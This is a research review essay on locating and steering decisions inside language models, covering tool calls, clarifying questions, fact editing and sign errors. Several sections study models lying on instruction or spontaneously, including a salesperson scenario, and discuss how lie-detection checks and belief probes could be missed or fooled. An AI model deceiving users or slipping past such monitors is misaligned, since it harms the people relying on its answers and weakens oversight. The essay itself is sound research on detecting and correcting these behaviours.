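There is less reason to locate a decision inside a model if researchers can read it anywhere in the model and change it with ordinary text. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) did both for needless tool calls in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. By default, the models they studied used tools even for questions as easy as the capital of France. The researchers built a benchmark of 2,250 single-step tasks, some of which a model can solve alone and some of which it almost certainly can't.

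One study first recorded which training tasks each model failed without tools. A probe then used the model's state at the last prompt token, combined across all layers, to predict whether a new task would need a tool, with an AUC between 0.89 and 0.96 in six Qwen3 and Llama models. The method is useful because the probe predicts whether the model needs a tool, which can differ from whether it is about to call one.

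If the probe's score was below a threshold, the program began the model's response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it began with a sentence saying that a tool was necessary. The model wrote the rest and could ignore the suggestion. At the middle threshold, tool calls fell by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Telling the models that tools were expensive cut almost as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because the models also skipped calls they needed.

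Asking the model whether it could manage alone worked less well than using the probe. At about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B reached 90.4% accuracy when the program relied on the probe and 87.1% when it relied on the model's answer. Fine-tuning the model on 6,000 examples of appropriate behaviour didn't reduce its calls, although other training methods might.

Results differed between model families, which the averages don't show. The four Qwen3 models lost at most a few points of accuracy, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 69.7%. Llama-3.3-70B made far fewer calls and became more accurate, but changing the threshold hardly affected either number. Its improvement seems to have come from starting with a sentence of this kind, regardless of which one the probe chose. Forcing the format of a direct answer or a tool call gave much more control over the number of calls, but accuracy was lower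 at every threshold and fell to 34% when the program allowed few calls.

For this decision, detection plus a sentence of text was enough in the Qwen3 models, and it added less than a millisecond of computation. The method didn't require knowing which layer or component the model relies on. Sun and colleagues didn't compare it with steering at a located site, so the result doesn't show that localisation would add nothing. The setting was also easy, because a wrong reading led only to a wasted call or a wrong answer, and the suggestion didn't conflict with the models' goals. A model with a harmful plan might continue with it after a reassuring first sentence, much as Llama-3.3-70B often ignored text inserted as if it had just written it.

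### Where an instructed lie takes shape

Lies are a harder test, because the model has to hold back an answer it could give. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about simple facts such as the capital of Australia. Chat models process a few fixed template tokens between the user's message and their response. When the researchers applied the logit lens to these tokens, they saw candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in the middle and late layers.

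To test whether the lie depends on these tokens, they set the MLP outputs there to zero, five layers at a time. Zeroing them in roughly the first 15 layers made the model much worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. The same change did much less damage when the model had been told to answer truthfully. Blocking attention between particular tokens then suggested that the template tokens collect the subject of the question, such as "Australia", around layer 10, and the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. The final token reads the result around layer 13.

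The model's lying depends on only a few attention heads. Huan and colleagues selected questions that the model normally got wrong less than 10% of the time but lied about more than 90% of the time when asked to. They found the head whose removal reduced lying most, then the head that reduced it most in combination with the first, and so on. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads brought the rate of false answers down to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. With 20 heads off, the model also stopped describing Jeff Bezos as a cook from New Orleans and wrote about Amazon instead.

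Steering in layers 10 to 15 was weaker but adjustable. It raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% while the model was still instructed to lie. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 61.3% to 59.7%. That drop was measured with steering, so it doesn't show how switching off the heads would affect other abilities. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers found a similar arrangement in somewhat later layers.

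This is one of the more complete localisations in a language model, with tokens, layers and heads each supported by a causal test. But it may have located something narrower than lying. The model was explicitly told to say something false, and some of the important attention carried that instruction to the template tokens. Heads that pass on the instruction "tell a lie" would look like lying heads in all these tests. The comparison with truthful answers doesn't rule this out, because a plain factual question contains no instruction that changes the answer. A better control would be an honest task with such an instruction, for example to name the country's second-largest city.

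Huan and colleagues also tested a case in which the model had an incentive to lie but no direct order to do so. The model played a salesperson talking to a buyer over three rounds about a product with known faults. Steering it towards honesty generally reduced sales, but at the same level of honesty, a steered model sold more than one that was only given different instructions. This supports using the steering direction even when the model hasn't been told to lie, but it doesn't show that the salesperson's lies form at the template tokens or pass through the same 12 heads.

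### Lies that nobody asked for

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of lie in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In both, the prompt described a scenario and a true fact, and a user asked about it. For instructed lies, the prompt also told the model to make something up or leave something out. For spontaneous lies, it only gave the model an incentive to lie, and another model judged whether the response was deceptive.

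A probe applied to the words of the response could tell spontaneous lies from honest answers with 93% accuracy, where 50% is chance. At the last prompt token, accuracy was 53%, so the probe found almost no sign of a coming lie before the model began to write. A probe trained on spontaneous lies also recognised 98% of cases in the instructed set. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that learns to find them generalises better.

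Yet the best steering vectors came from the last prompt token. Luikham computed them from the model's states at that token before honest and deceptive responses, then used them to steer layers 19 to 32 throughout the response. In scenarios where the model had made something up without being told to, steering with the vector from instructed lies made 96.6% of responses honest, compared with 86.2% for the vector from spontaneous lies and an average of 35% for random vectors. There were few such scenarios, because the model seldom invented facts unprompted, and the first two percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29. For lies of omission, which were more common, steering lowered the average deception score from 49.7 to 17.4 or 14.0 out of 100, depending on the vector.

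Luikham took the vectors from the last prompt token but applied them to every token, so their effect does not show that the model settles on the lie at the last prompt token. The two kinds of vector were also almost unrelated at layer 35, where the probes worked best, with a cosine similarity of 0.05 for invented facts. It is therefore doubtful that both represent a single plan to lie at that token. They may instead change how openly the model shares what it knows while it writes.

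These results come from one model and invented scenarios, and stronger steering made the model's text less coherent. But they suggest that a safeguard based on Huan and colleagues' template tokens could miss unprompted lies, which matter most. When the prompt contains an order to lie, the model can prepare the lie before it writes. An unprompted lie may take shape only during the response, after a check at the last prompt token has already run.

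## An agent that asks needless questions: locating, steering and editing one decision

A model can decide to ask a clarifying question before it writes its first word, just as it can decide to make a tool call. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask which draft the user means when only one draft fits the request. They located this decision in several open models, steered it at that location, and then trained the models to stop asking needless questions. They also compared steering with a plain instruction, and compared training only the located layers with ordinary training.

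### One request and three items

In each episode, the agent gets a one-line request, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items with their attributes. It must reply in one line, either naming the item to act on or asking a question. The scenarios come in pairs with identical requests, but the request is clear given one list and ambiguous given the other. The software will not run if the two prompts differ in anything but the items.

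Zavattari and colleagues wanted to use the moments when a human supervisor steps in to label where a model's computation goes wrong. Their experiments replaced the human with a fixed rule that has access to the right answer and responds to each mistake by supplying the correct reply. An independent annotator judged 60 episodes without seeing the right answers and agreed closely with the rule (kappa 0.90, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

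To find what separates needless questions from direct actions, the researchers needed models that, given clear requests, sometimes asked a needless question and sometimes acted directly. Only five of 13 model families qualified. Of the others, three asked about every clear request, two almost never asked even about ambiguous ones, and three could not keep to the reply format. Among the five, Phi-4 asked needless questions on about 36% of clear requests, and the other four on more than 80%.

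The researchers first planned to study a different failure, in which agents repeated a question the user had already answered. Three models did this in 45% to 67% of episodes. Both models they retested stopped doing it once the prompt included the agent's own earlier question. The fault was in the surrounding software, so trying to fix it inside the model would have targeted the wrong component.

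### Moving one coordinate

The researchers read and changed the model's state only at the last token of the prompt. A linear probe there predicted almost perfectly whether the model would ask, in the middle or late layers of all five models. But on Qwen, a classifier that used only the contents of the prompt did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99. They therefore relied on an intervention. With d as the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they changed the state h as follows:

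h_new = h + (c − d·h) · d

This sets the state's coordinate along d to c and leaves the rest alone. They tried two values of c. The milder one was the average coordinate in episodes where the model acted, m_act. The stronger one went further by the whole distance between the two averages:

c = m_act + (m_act − m_ask)

They used training episodes to choose the layer and strength, then tested that choice once on new episodes. The table shows the share of needless questions that turned into actions.

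| Model | Layer | Stronger change | Milder change | Random direction, milder change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 (78% depth) | 97% | 20% | 0 of 74 |
| gemma-2-2b | 21 of 26 (81%) | 83% | 12% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 of 32 (66%) | 72% | 20% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 of 40 (55%) | 95% | 16% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 | 22 of 40 (55%) | 100% | 75% | 0 of 24 |

These figures measure only whether the first token of an action became more likely than the first token of a question. When Qwen wrote its whole reply, it acted on the correct item in 95% of cases. Gemma acted on the correct item in all 65 cases where a question became an action.

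The random directions are a weaker control than they appear in the table. The researchers tested them only with the milder recipe, which hardly moves the state along a random direction because the two averages are nearly equal along it. The control rules out a fault in the procedure, but an equally large push in some other direction might also work.

In four of the models, setting the coordinate to the value it normally has when the model acts instead of asking changed at most a fifth of the decisions. Changing most of them required pushing it well beyond that value. The coordinate is an effective place to intervene, but it probably accounts for only part of the normal difference between asking and acting.

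### A belief that does not drive the question

A model might ask a needless question because it represents the request as ambiguous. To check this, Zavattari and colleagues trained a second probe to read from the model's state whether the request was ambiguous. In four of the model families, the probe classified the request as clear even when the model went on to ask. On average, these episodes lay 65% to 84% as far from the probe's boundary as episodes in which the model acted. In Phi-4 the figure was only 29%, so its needless questions seem to reflect some uncertainty about the request. Detecting ambiguity better might therefore help Phi-4, but the other four already represent the request as clear.

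The researchers then changed this belief in Qwen and gemma. When they made the state strongly represent a clear request, this removed at most one of 74 needless questions in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma. When they made it represent an ambiguous request in episodes where the model had acted, Qwen asked no new questions in 13 attempts and gemma asked one in 12.

They did not run this test on OLMo-3 or Mistral-Nemo. For those two models, the evidence is that the belief is readable and that its direction is almost at right angles to the decision's direction. The test also changed the belief only at the last prompt token and along one direction, so the models could have used the belief at an earlier token or in a form this probe does not capture.

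Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found a similar split when models decide whether to use a calculator or a search tool. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, four Qwen and Llama models chose wrongly on 26.5% to 54% of arithmetic problems. Probes could often decode both whether a tool was needed and whether the model would call one, but the directions they used for the two were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last prompt token. In the two models whose errors they traced, most wrong choices occurred when the probe had correctly identified whether a tool was needed.

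Cheng and colleagues then used the probe's estimate of whether a tool was needed to override the model's choice, forcing or blocking the token that opens a tool call. This cut wrong choices by 35% to 77% without changing the model's internal state.

### Steering when the two probes disagree

Zavattari and colleagues also used the belief probe to decide when to intervene. Their program steered only if the belief probe classified the request as clear but the decision probe predicted that the model would ask a question. It then changed the state once, at the last prompt token, before the model wrote its reply.

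They measured success by how much work was left for a simulated supervisor:

B = (W + 2I) / N

Here N is the number of episodes, W the number the supervisor watched, and I the number of those in which it had to intervene. The supervisor has a trust score t, which starts at 0.5, and watches each episode with probability 1 − t. Trust drops to zero after an intervention and rises by 0.1, to a maximum of 0.95, after each watched episode without a mistake. Mistakes in unwatched episodes carry no penalty.

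On three sets of 200 new episodes, steering reduced Qwen's burden by 73%, 91% and 87%. These percentages depend heavily on which episodes the supervisor happens to watch. For the first set, the reduction ranged from 45% to 95% when the researchers varied only the supervisor's random choices. The count of all mistakes, watched or not, is more reliable, and it fell from 91 to 24, from 86 to 17 and from 95 to 16.

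A system prompt telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions increased the supervisor's interventions from 67, 65 and 72 to 80, 66 and 82, whereas steering had reduced them to 9, 0 and 2.

But this is only one instruction, and it applied to every request, while the steering was selective. A fairer comparison would use the same two probes to decide when to change the text. Every reply starts by announcing an action or a question, so the program could have written the first word of an action announcement whenever the probes disagreed. Zavattari and colleagues don't report such a test, so their results do not establish that steering at the located layer is better than writing that one word.

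Steering also made Qwen act without asking on two to four more of the roughly 100 ambiguous requests in each set. The burden formula counts each of these errors the same as a needless question, although shipping the wrong draft is usually worse. Zavattari and colleagues warn that someone could craft a request to fool the belief probe, and the program would then force Qwen to act without asking.

In gemma, a direction the researchers included as a control worked better than the decision probe's direction. They computed the control direction from the difference between the model's states when it was told always to ask and when it was told never to ask. With the milder change, the control direction turned all 76 needless questions into actions, while the probe's direction turned nine. When the program steered only on disagreement, the control direction cut the burden by 89% and the probe's direction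 cut it by 63%. The two directions overlap considerably in gemma (a cosine of about 0.5) but much less in Qwen (about 0.1), where the control did little.

Zavattari and colleagues conclude that the intervention is selective because of the rule for when to steer, and that the best steering direction varies between models. The belief probe is therefore useful for timing the intervention, even though changing the belief has no effect.

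They also examined gemma's decision with a sparse autoencoder. Changing features specific to the decision, some with labels such as "user choices" and "unclear or undetermined", altered none of 78 needless questions. Changing the ten features that best predicted the decision altered seven. Four of those ten were among the features the decision shared with the control direction, and the labels of the shared features included words for questions and actions. The location in gemma may therefore have more to do with writing the opening word than with judging the request. This is tentative, because the test covered one layer and used only the milder change.

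### Training only the located layers

Steering requires the probes to run alongside the model, which a permanent change to the weights would avoid. For this, Zavattari and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W_new = W + B·A

A and B are narrow matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than W. For each model, the researchers trained one version with additions only in the layers around the located site and another with additions in every layer. In Qwen, the localised version covered layers 24 to 31 and had 3.3 million trained numbers, compared with 15 million in the full version. Both versions learned to imitate the same examples, which used the rule's correction where there was one and the model's own reply elsewhere.

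A version passed if it met four conditions:

- It at least halved the supervisor's interventions.
- It cut the burden by at least half.
- It lost no more than ten of about 100 legitimate questions.
- Its score on a 50-item test of general ability fell by no more than five points.

| Model | Localised edit | Imitation training in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 runs | Passed 0 of 3; lost 11 to 14 legitimate questions |
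| gemma-2-2b | Failed its only run; never asked again | Passed its only run |
| OLMo-3-7B | Passed 0 of 3; lost 12 to 15 legitimate questions | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Passed 0 of 3; lost 51 to 92 legitimate questions | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

In Qwen, both kinds of training reduced the burden by similar amounts, 84% to 86% for the localised edit and 78% to 86% for full training. The localised edit was more specific. Full training also made Qwen repeat questions the user had already answered, in 9 to 15 of 100 episodes. The original model did not do this, and the prompt now showed the earlier question, so this time the changed weights caused the repetition.

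Some of these verdicts are close. Full training on Qwen and the localised edit on OLMo-3 each exceeded the limit of ten questions by at most five, so both would have passed with a limit of 15. The localised edit failed much more clearly on gemma and Mistral-Nemo, which lost most of their legitimate questions.

Widening the edit in gemma helps to explain why it failed. With additions in three layers, the model could not learn the corrections. With 8 to 12 layers, it learned never to ask. It learned to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones only when the additions covered 18 of its 26 layers. Narrower edits could not teach gemma when the correction should apply, and an edit to 69% of the layers is hardly localised.

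Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, found a related pattern when they trained additions to Llama-3.1-8B to make it follow rules that apply only under certain conditions. Additions to the late layers alone taught the model the required action almost as well as additions to every layer (93.1% against 94.0%). But additions to the middle layers made it 21.6 percentage points better than additions to the late layers at withholding the action when the rule didn't apply. The middle layers had this advantage in all five models the researchers tested.

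This fits gemma, where the located site is late in the model. It does not fit Qwen, where the localised edit worked even though the site is almost as late, or Mistral-Nemo, which stopped asking after an edit around the middle of the model. The layer where steering changes a decision is not necessarily the best place to teach a model when to make that decision.

The localised edit was unstable on Phi-4, where it cut the burden by 28%, 49.5% and 72%. This is partly due to the measure, because Phi-4 asked few needless questions to begin with, so most of its burden came from watching, which falls only slowly as trust recovers. Total mistakes fell by 64%, 61% and 91%, a better result than one pass in three suggests.

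### Two rules that did not predict the outcome

After the first two models, Zavattari and colleagues proposed a rule for predicting before training whether a localised edit will work. They expected it to work where the decision's direction overlaps little with the control direction, as in Qwen, and to fail where they overlap a lot, as in gemma. OLMo-3 had the smallest overlap of all, a cosine of 0.07, so under this rule the localised edit should have passed and full training should have failed, but the opposite happened.

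They then proposed a second rule based on depth. In an early search, OLMo-3's most effective layer was about halfway through the model, so perhaps the later layers could undo the edit. Both rules correctly predicted that the localised edit would fail on Mistral-Nemo. For Phi-4, the overlap rule predicted a pass, while the depth rule predicted that the model would lose too many legitimate questions. In the first run, Phi-4 lost only nine legitimate questions, but its burden fell by too little to pass, so both rules were wrong. The researchers had decided in advance when to stop, and did not fit a third rule.

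The later Phi-4 runs make this less conclusive. In the second run, the model lost too many legitimate questions, as the depth rule predicted. In the third, the localised edit passed, as the overlap rule predicted. The case against the overlap rule is still strong because the localised edit also failed in all three runs on OLMo-3. The depth rule was wrong in two of three runs on a single model. For now, the only reliable way to choose between the two kinds of training is to try both and check what else changes.

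### From one reply to a longer plan

This decision is not a plan by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which requires a plan to affect something later than the next token. The model's state at the last prompt token directly determines the next token, which opens either a question or an action. The model must still pick the right item, but the experiments did not locate that choice.

Longer sequences of actions are harder to find. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes and trained decoders to predict its upcoming moves from its internal state. After the model had reasoned in writing, the best decoder identified the next move 66.5% of the time. At best, a decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. That is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing,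 but too unreliable for intervening on the whole route.

In preliminary tests, Arghal and colleagues could change the model's moves only by patching all layers at once, either at the tokens describing the maze or just before the move. Patching a single layer at the formatting tokens had no effect. Zavattari and colleagues had intervened successfully at one layer and one formatting token, but their agents wrote no reasoning between that token and the action.

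Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model in a maze with a key and a locked door. They stopped it at many points in its written reasoning and forced it to choose a move, and found that its choice typically settled about halfway through. They then steered its state over the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far. This produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same as steering in a random direction. Replacing the whole state over those tokens worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

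Changing the text worked much better. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability of at least 95%, the added sentence changed its choice 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed 9.6% of choices overall. For a model that reasons in writing, editing the text may work better than intervening at a single site in its internal state.

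A little evidence suggests that intervening at a located site can change an agent's behavior in longer tasks. *The Lever Is Late* (2026) describes a coding agent that kept working without declaring its task finished. Changing the readable signal that the task was done had no effect, but patching late layers made the agent finish in 5 of 12 cases.

In a task with many steps, unlike one with a single reply, we also have to decide when to intervene. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Uncertainty to Action* by inserting corrective messages into 1,864 runs of two agents, one step at a time, and letting each run continue to the end. None of 14 measures of the model's uncertainty reliably identified the step where a correction would help. Correcting a successful run at a random step made it more likely to fail.

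A monitor that Li and colleagues trained on the outcomes did better and improved the agents' results by 7.8 percentage points on average. But training it required about 82,000 continuations and a reliable score for each one. If a model were pursuing a harmful plan that nobody had recognised, developers would have no such scores to train on.

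## Facts and minus signs: when a well-located computation was not the place to intervene

Zavattari and colleagues found that the layer where steering changed an agent's decision was not always the right place to train a better decision. Hase, Bansal and colleagues had found a similar problem with facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Attempts to intervene on a located plan rely on the same inference, that finding where a model computes something tells you where to change it, although recalling a fact and writing a minus sign in a calculation are not planning.

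### Where a model holds a fact and where to edit it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that changes a single fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer. They chose the layer with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. To trace "The Space Needle is in the city of", researchers add random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name. In one model, this cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. They then restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

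tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

Averaged over many facts, the effect was largest in fairly early layers, and edits there worked. Hase and colleagues checked whether this match also held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. ROME and its successor edit layers 4 to 9, but tracing located many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

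The researchers then used ROME at nine different layers to insert a false answer for each fact, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. With p as the probability of the false answer, they scored each edit by how much of the possible increase it achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and how easily it could be rewritten there was slightly negative (−0.13), though it should be positive if tracing shows where to edit. In most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

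ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, where there were more failures to predict. Across these combinations of method and goal, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points. The largest addition came from an artificial task that used the same noised input as the tracing.

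Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several other layers contribute, since all of them add to the same residual stream. On this view, tracing finds where a fact is present during a run, while editing depends on which weights can change the answer. They still see value in tracing, because it helped reveal that the last token of the subject's name matters, and ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. Tracing may therefore have helped choose the token position, even though it didn't help choose the layer.

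### The best edit at the chosen site and elsewhere

Researchers also often treat a successful edit as evidence that they found the right location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this argument on Inference-Time Intervention, a method that makes a model's answers more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a small open model. It selects the 16 heads whose outputs best separate true answers from false ones, then steers each head along the difference between its average outputs for the two.

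Wang and Veitch scored the model's answers for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two averages, so that a model couldn't do well by saying nothing useful. Steering the 16 selected heads worked much better than steering 16 random ones, which often had no noticeable effect. They repeated the comparison with 16 random sets, and a difference as large as the one they found would be very unlikely by chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the selected heads have a special role in truthfulness.

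But the same data had determined both the choice of heads and the steering vectors. If a head's outputs hardly differ between true and false answers, its steering vector is mostly noise, and steering will fail there even if a better vector would have worked. A fair comparison needs the best possible edit at each location. Wang and Veitch approximated this by training the edit:

r_new = r + (a·o) · Σ_h W_h b_h

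Here r is the residual stream after the attention block, o contains the outputs of all the heads in that layer, and W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the stream. The sum includes only the heads chosen for the edit. Training adjusts b_h, the vector added at each head, and a, which makes the strength of the edit depend on the current input. The edit is meant to make the model prefer true answers to false ones on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. To get an upper limit, the researchers trained an edit that could use every head.

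Trained edits at the 16 selected heads came close to this limit, but trained edits at the 16 random heads were often just as good. Wang and Veitch then chose 24 heads at random and trained an edit at each one separately. Five of these edits worked as well as fine-tuning across all heads, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. If edits at several unrelated heads work equally well, the success of one doesn't show that the model represents truthfulness at that head.

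Each single-head edit writes through one head, but its strength, a·o, depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. A trained edit can also add a behaviour that the model's own computation at that site never produced. When such an edit works, it shows that later layers respond to what the head writes, which may be true of many heads.

This is a bigger problem for evidence from steering than for evidence from patching whole states. If a steering vector fails at the newline, a better one might still succeed. But when Ma and Rui replaced the entire state at the newline in Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme hardly ever changed, and a badly chosen steering vector can't explain that. Patching can also mislead when it replaces only part of a state. Wang and Veitch cite Makelov and colleagues (2023), who showed that such a patch can take effect through a normally dormant pathway.

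### One wrong sign in a long calculation

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, used the same method of locating computations and the same kind of intervention on five open models to test whether similar locations gave similar control. They studied calculations that go wrong because of a single plus or minus sign. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B had to find the determinant of a 4-by-4 matrix, which is a sum of four terms with alternating signs. The model wrote a minus instead of a plus before the third term, which turned −120 into +120. It did the rest of the calculation correctly but got 323 instead of 83.

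The researchers collected errors of this kind from determinants and from integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign each time it is applied. With correct solutions added for comparison, they had 3,253 cases. They used 1,000 to choose layers and set criteria for success, then tested their predictions on the other 2,253.

For each case, they replayed the model's own text up to the token before the sign and applied the logit lens after every layer. The "lead" at each layer was the score of the sign the model wrote minus the score of the other sign. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task. It usually peaked there for correct signs too, except in Gemma's determinants.

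Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the models determine the sign late. Their logit lens results don't fully support this, because the method could miss a sign that the model had already determined but represented in another form.

To change the sign, they took the vector that the model's output step uses to score "−" and subtracted the one for "+". After adjusting for the final rescaling step, they scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction, d. They then changed the MLP output m at two late layers:

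m_new = m − α · (m·d) · d

With α = 1, this removes the part of the output that favours one sign over the other. With α = 3, it replaces that part with a push twice as large in the opposite direction. The table shows results for α = 3 on the held-out cases. The column for late peaks covers all the errors with a clear lead.

| Model | Determinant errors with a late peak | Minus signs flipped in determinant errors | Minus signs flipped in integration errors | Minus signs flipped in correct determinants |
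|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 41% | 54% | 75% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 70% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 24% | 40% | 40% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 4% | 4% | 1% |

The highest rate, 93%, represents 13 of 14 integration errors in Llama. A flip means only that the other sign now has the higher score at that token. The researchers could not check at scale whether the models then reached the right answer, because many steered solutions ended without a readable answer.

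Even if steering reliably flipped wrong signs, it would not be a repair, because it can also flip correct ones. In Llama, the same steering flipped all 24 of the correct minus signs tested in integration problems (last column). The direction represents "minus", not whether a minus is correct. It comes from the model's output vocabulary, so the intervention resembles steering a model towards the name of a different tool just before it writes the tool's name. Correcting errors this way would require a separate method for recognising them.

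### Stamps, amplifiers and a rescue layer

To compare how the late layers produce the sign, Agarwal and colleagues then measured how much each layer's MLP adds directly to the lead. They found two main patterns: a "stamp", which pushes towards minus regardless of which sign the model is writing, and an "amplifier", which pushes towards whichever sign the model already favours.

Cases where the model wrote a plus by mistake distinguish the two. There, layer 75 of Qwen lowers the plus's lead by 0.72 on average, while layer 79 of Llama raises it by 2.99. None of the layers the researchers had picked out in any model acted as a stamp for plus. The researchers suggest that this is because mathematical texts mark negative numbers with a sign and usually leave positive ones bare. Qwen's stamp in layer 78 was already present before instruction tuning.

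Qwen also has a "rescue layer", layer 77, which lies between the two stamps and pushes most strongly for plus when the model goes on to write a plus. Qwen tends to write a wrong minus when no other layer opposes the stamps strongly enough, so someone who found only the stamps would miss part of the cause.

A stamp is also hard to find by patching between good and bad runs, since it does the same thing in both. When the researchers replaced the outputs of Qwen's and Llama's late layers in faulty solutions with averages from correct ones, they repaired almost no errors. At Llama's layer 79, the replacement seemed to fix 27 of 189 errors, but the number fell to 8 when they averaged only over correct solutions with the same sign as the error. Most of the apparent repairs therefore came from a different mix of signs in the correct solutions. Patching could likewise miss a habit that contributes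 to a harmful plan but is equally active in harmless runs.

The results don't fit the conclusion by Agarwal and colleagues that stamps are easy to steer by subtraction and amplifiers are hard to steer that way. Llama has the clearest amplifier and also the highest success rate, while Qwen has the clearest stamps but was harder to steer than every model except Phi-4. This may be because the intervention subtracts a multiple of what a layer contributes, so it removes more from a layer that contributes more. In Llama's integration errors, steering reduced the wrong minus sign's lead by an average of 20.7.

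### Why Phi-4 was so hard to change

Phi-4 had the latest peaks of the five models, but steering flipped only 5 of 122 minus signs in determinant errors and 3 of 68 in integration errors. Steering did change the model's scores, lowering the lead on determinants by an average of 9.0, about twice as much as in Llama.

Phi-4's lead was very large to begin with. In the first batch of determinant errors, its median lead was 17.8, meaning the model gave the sign it wrote about 54 million times the probability of the other one. The medians for Gemma, Llama and Qwen were roughly 5.5 to 7.5, and Mistral's was lower still. On integration errors, most of Phi-4's leads were 28 or more. Steering reduced each lead roughly in proportion to its size, and on determinants a little over half of it remained. The only two determinant errors that flipped in this batch had started with leads of 3.5 and 3.75.

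The second reason is redundancy. Fifteen of Phi-4's MLP layers contribute to the wrong sign in determinants, and the two the researchers steered account for only 19% of the total from all MLPs. Much stronger steering can make up for this. With α = 12 at a single layer, 29 of 40 integration errors flipped, but the average push was larger than the largest lead in the set. When the researchers instead calculated the strength each error should need, steering both layers flipped 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors.

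Redundancy is easy to confuse with self-repair, the kind of compensation that backup heads provide. Agarwal and colleagues attribute part of their results to self-repair, but redundancy would explain much of them. In Qwen's determinant errors, ablating any one of five late layers lowered the lead by at most 0.46, while ablating all five lowered it by 2.52. The five separate effects add up to at most 2.3, so redundancy could account for most of the joint effect, with some compensation making up the rest.

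Ablating all fifteen contributing layers in Phi-4 reduced the lead by only 1.34. This seems to be stronger evidence of compensation, but the ablation replaced each layer's output with its average, which preserves any push the layer makes on every input. A constant push towards minus would survive, and most of Phi-4's errors were minus signs.

At the model's last layer, the size of the effect depended heavily on the method. Ablating that layer's MLP lowered the lead by 0.18, while subtracting three times its sign component lowered it by 3.55, or about 1.2 per unit of strength. No later layer could have compensated for the ablation, so it probably left most of the MLP's contribution to the lead in place. Subtracting the sign direction at all fifteen layers would be a better test of redundancy.

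Applying the same subtraction to the whole residual stream after the last layer, with any α above 1, would flip the sign in every model, because the lead is proportional to the stream's component along d. But this would amount to choosing the next token for the model. Phi-4 is therefore hard to steer at two particular layers, which together carry too little of the signal.

Agarwal and colleagues predicted from the first batch, before the final test, that Phi-4 would resist intervention. Its large margins are differences between two of the model's output scores, which any ordinary run provides, although Agarwal and colleagues write that they can be measured only by intervening. Someone planning an intervention could have checked the margins first and had good reason to expect Phi-4 to resist, without knowing anything about its layers.

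### Predicting an intervention's effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a more general way to predict whether steering will work. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the tokens associated with it. For a small push along a steering vector v, the change in that probability is approximately a product of three factors:

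change ≈ σ_p(J·v) × σ_p(r) × corr_p(r, J·v)

Here p is the model's current probability for each token, and r is 1 for each token that expresses the concept and 0 for the rest. J is the Jacobian of the tokens' scores with respect to the internal state. σ_p and corr_p are the standard deviation and correlation over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability.

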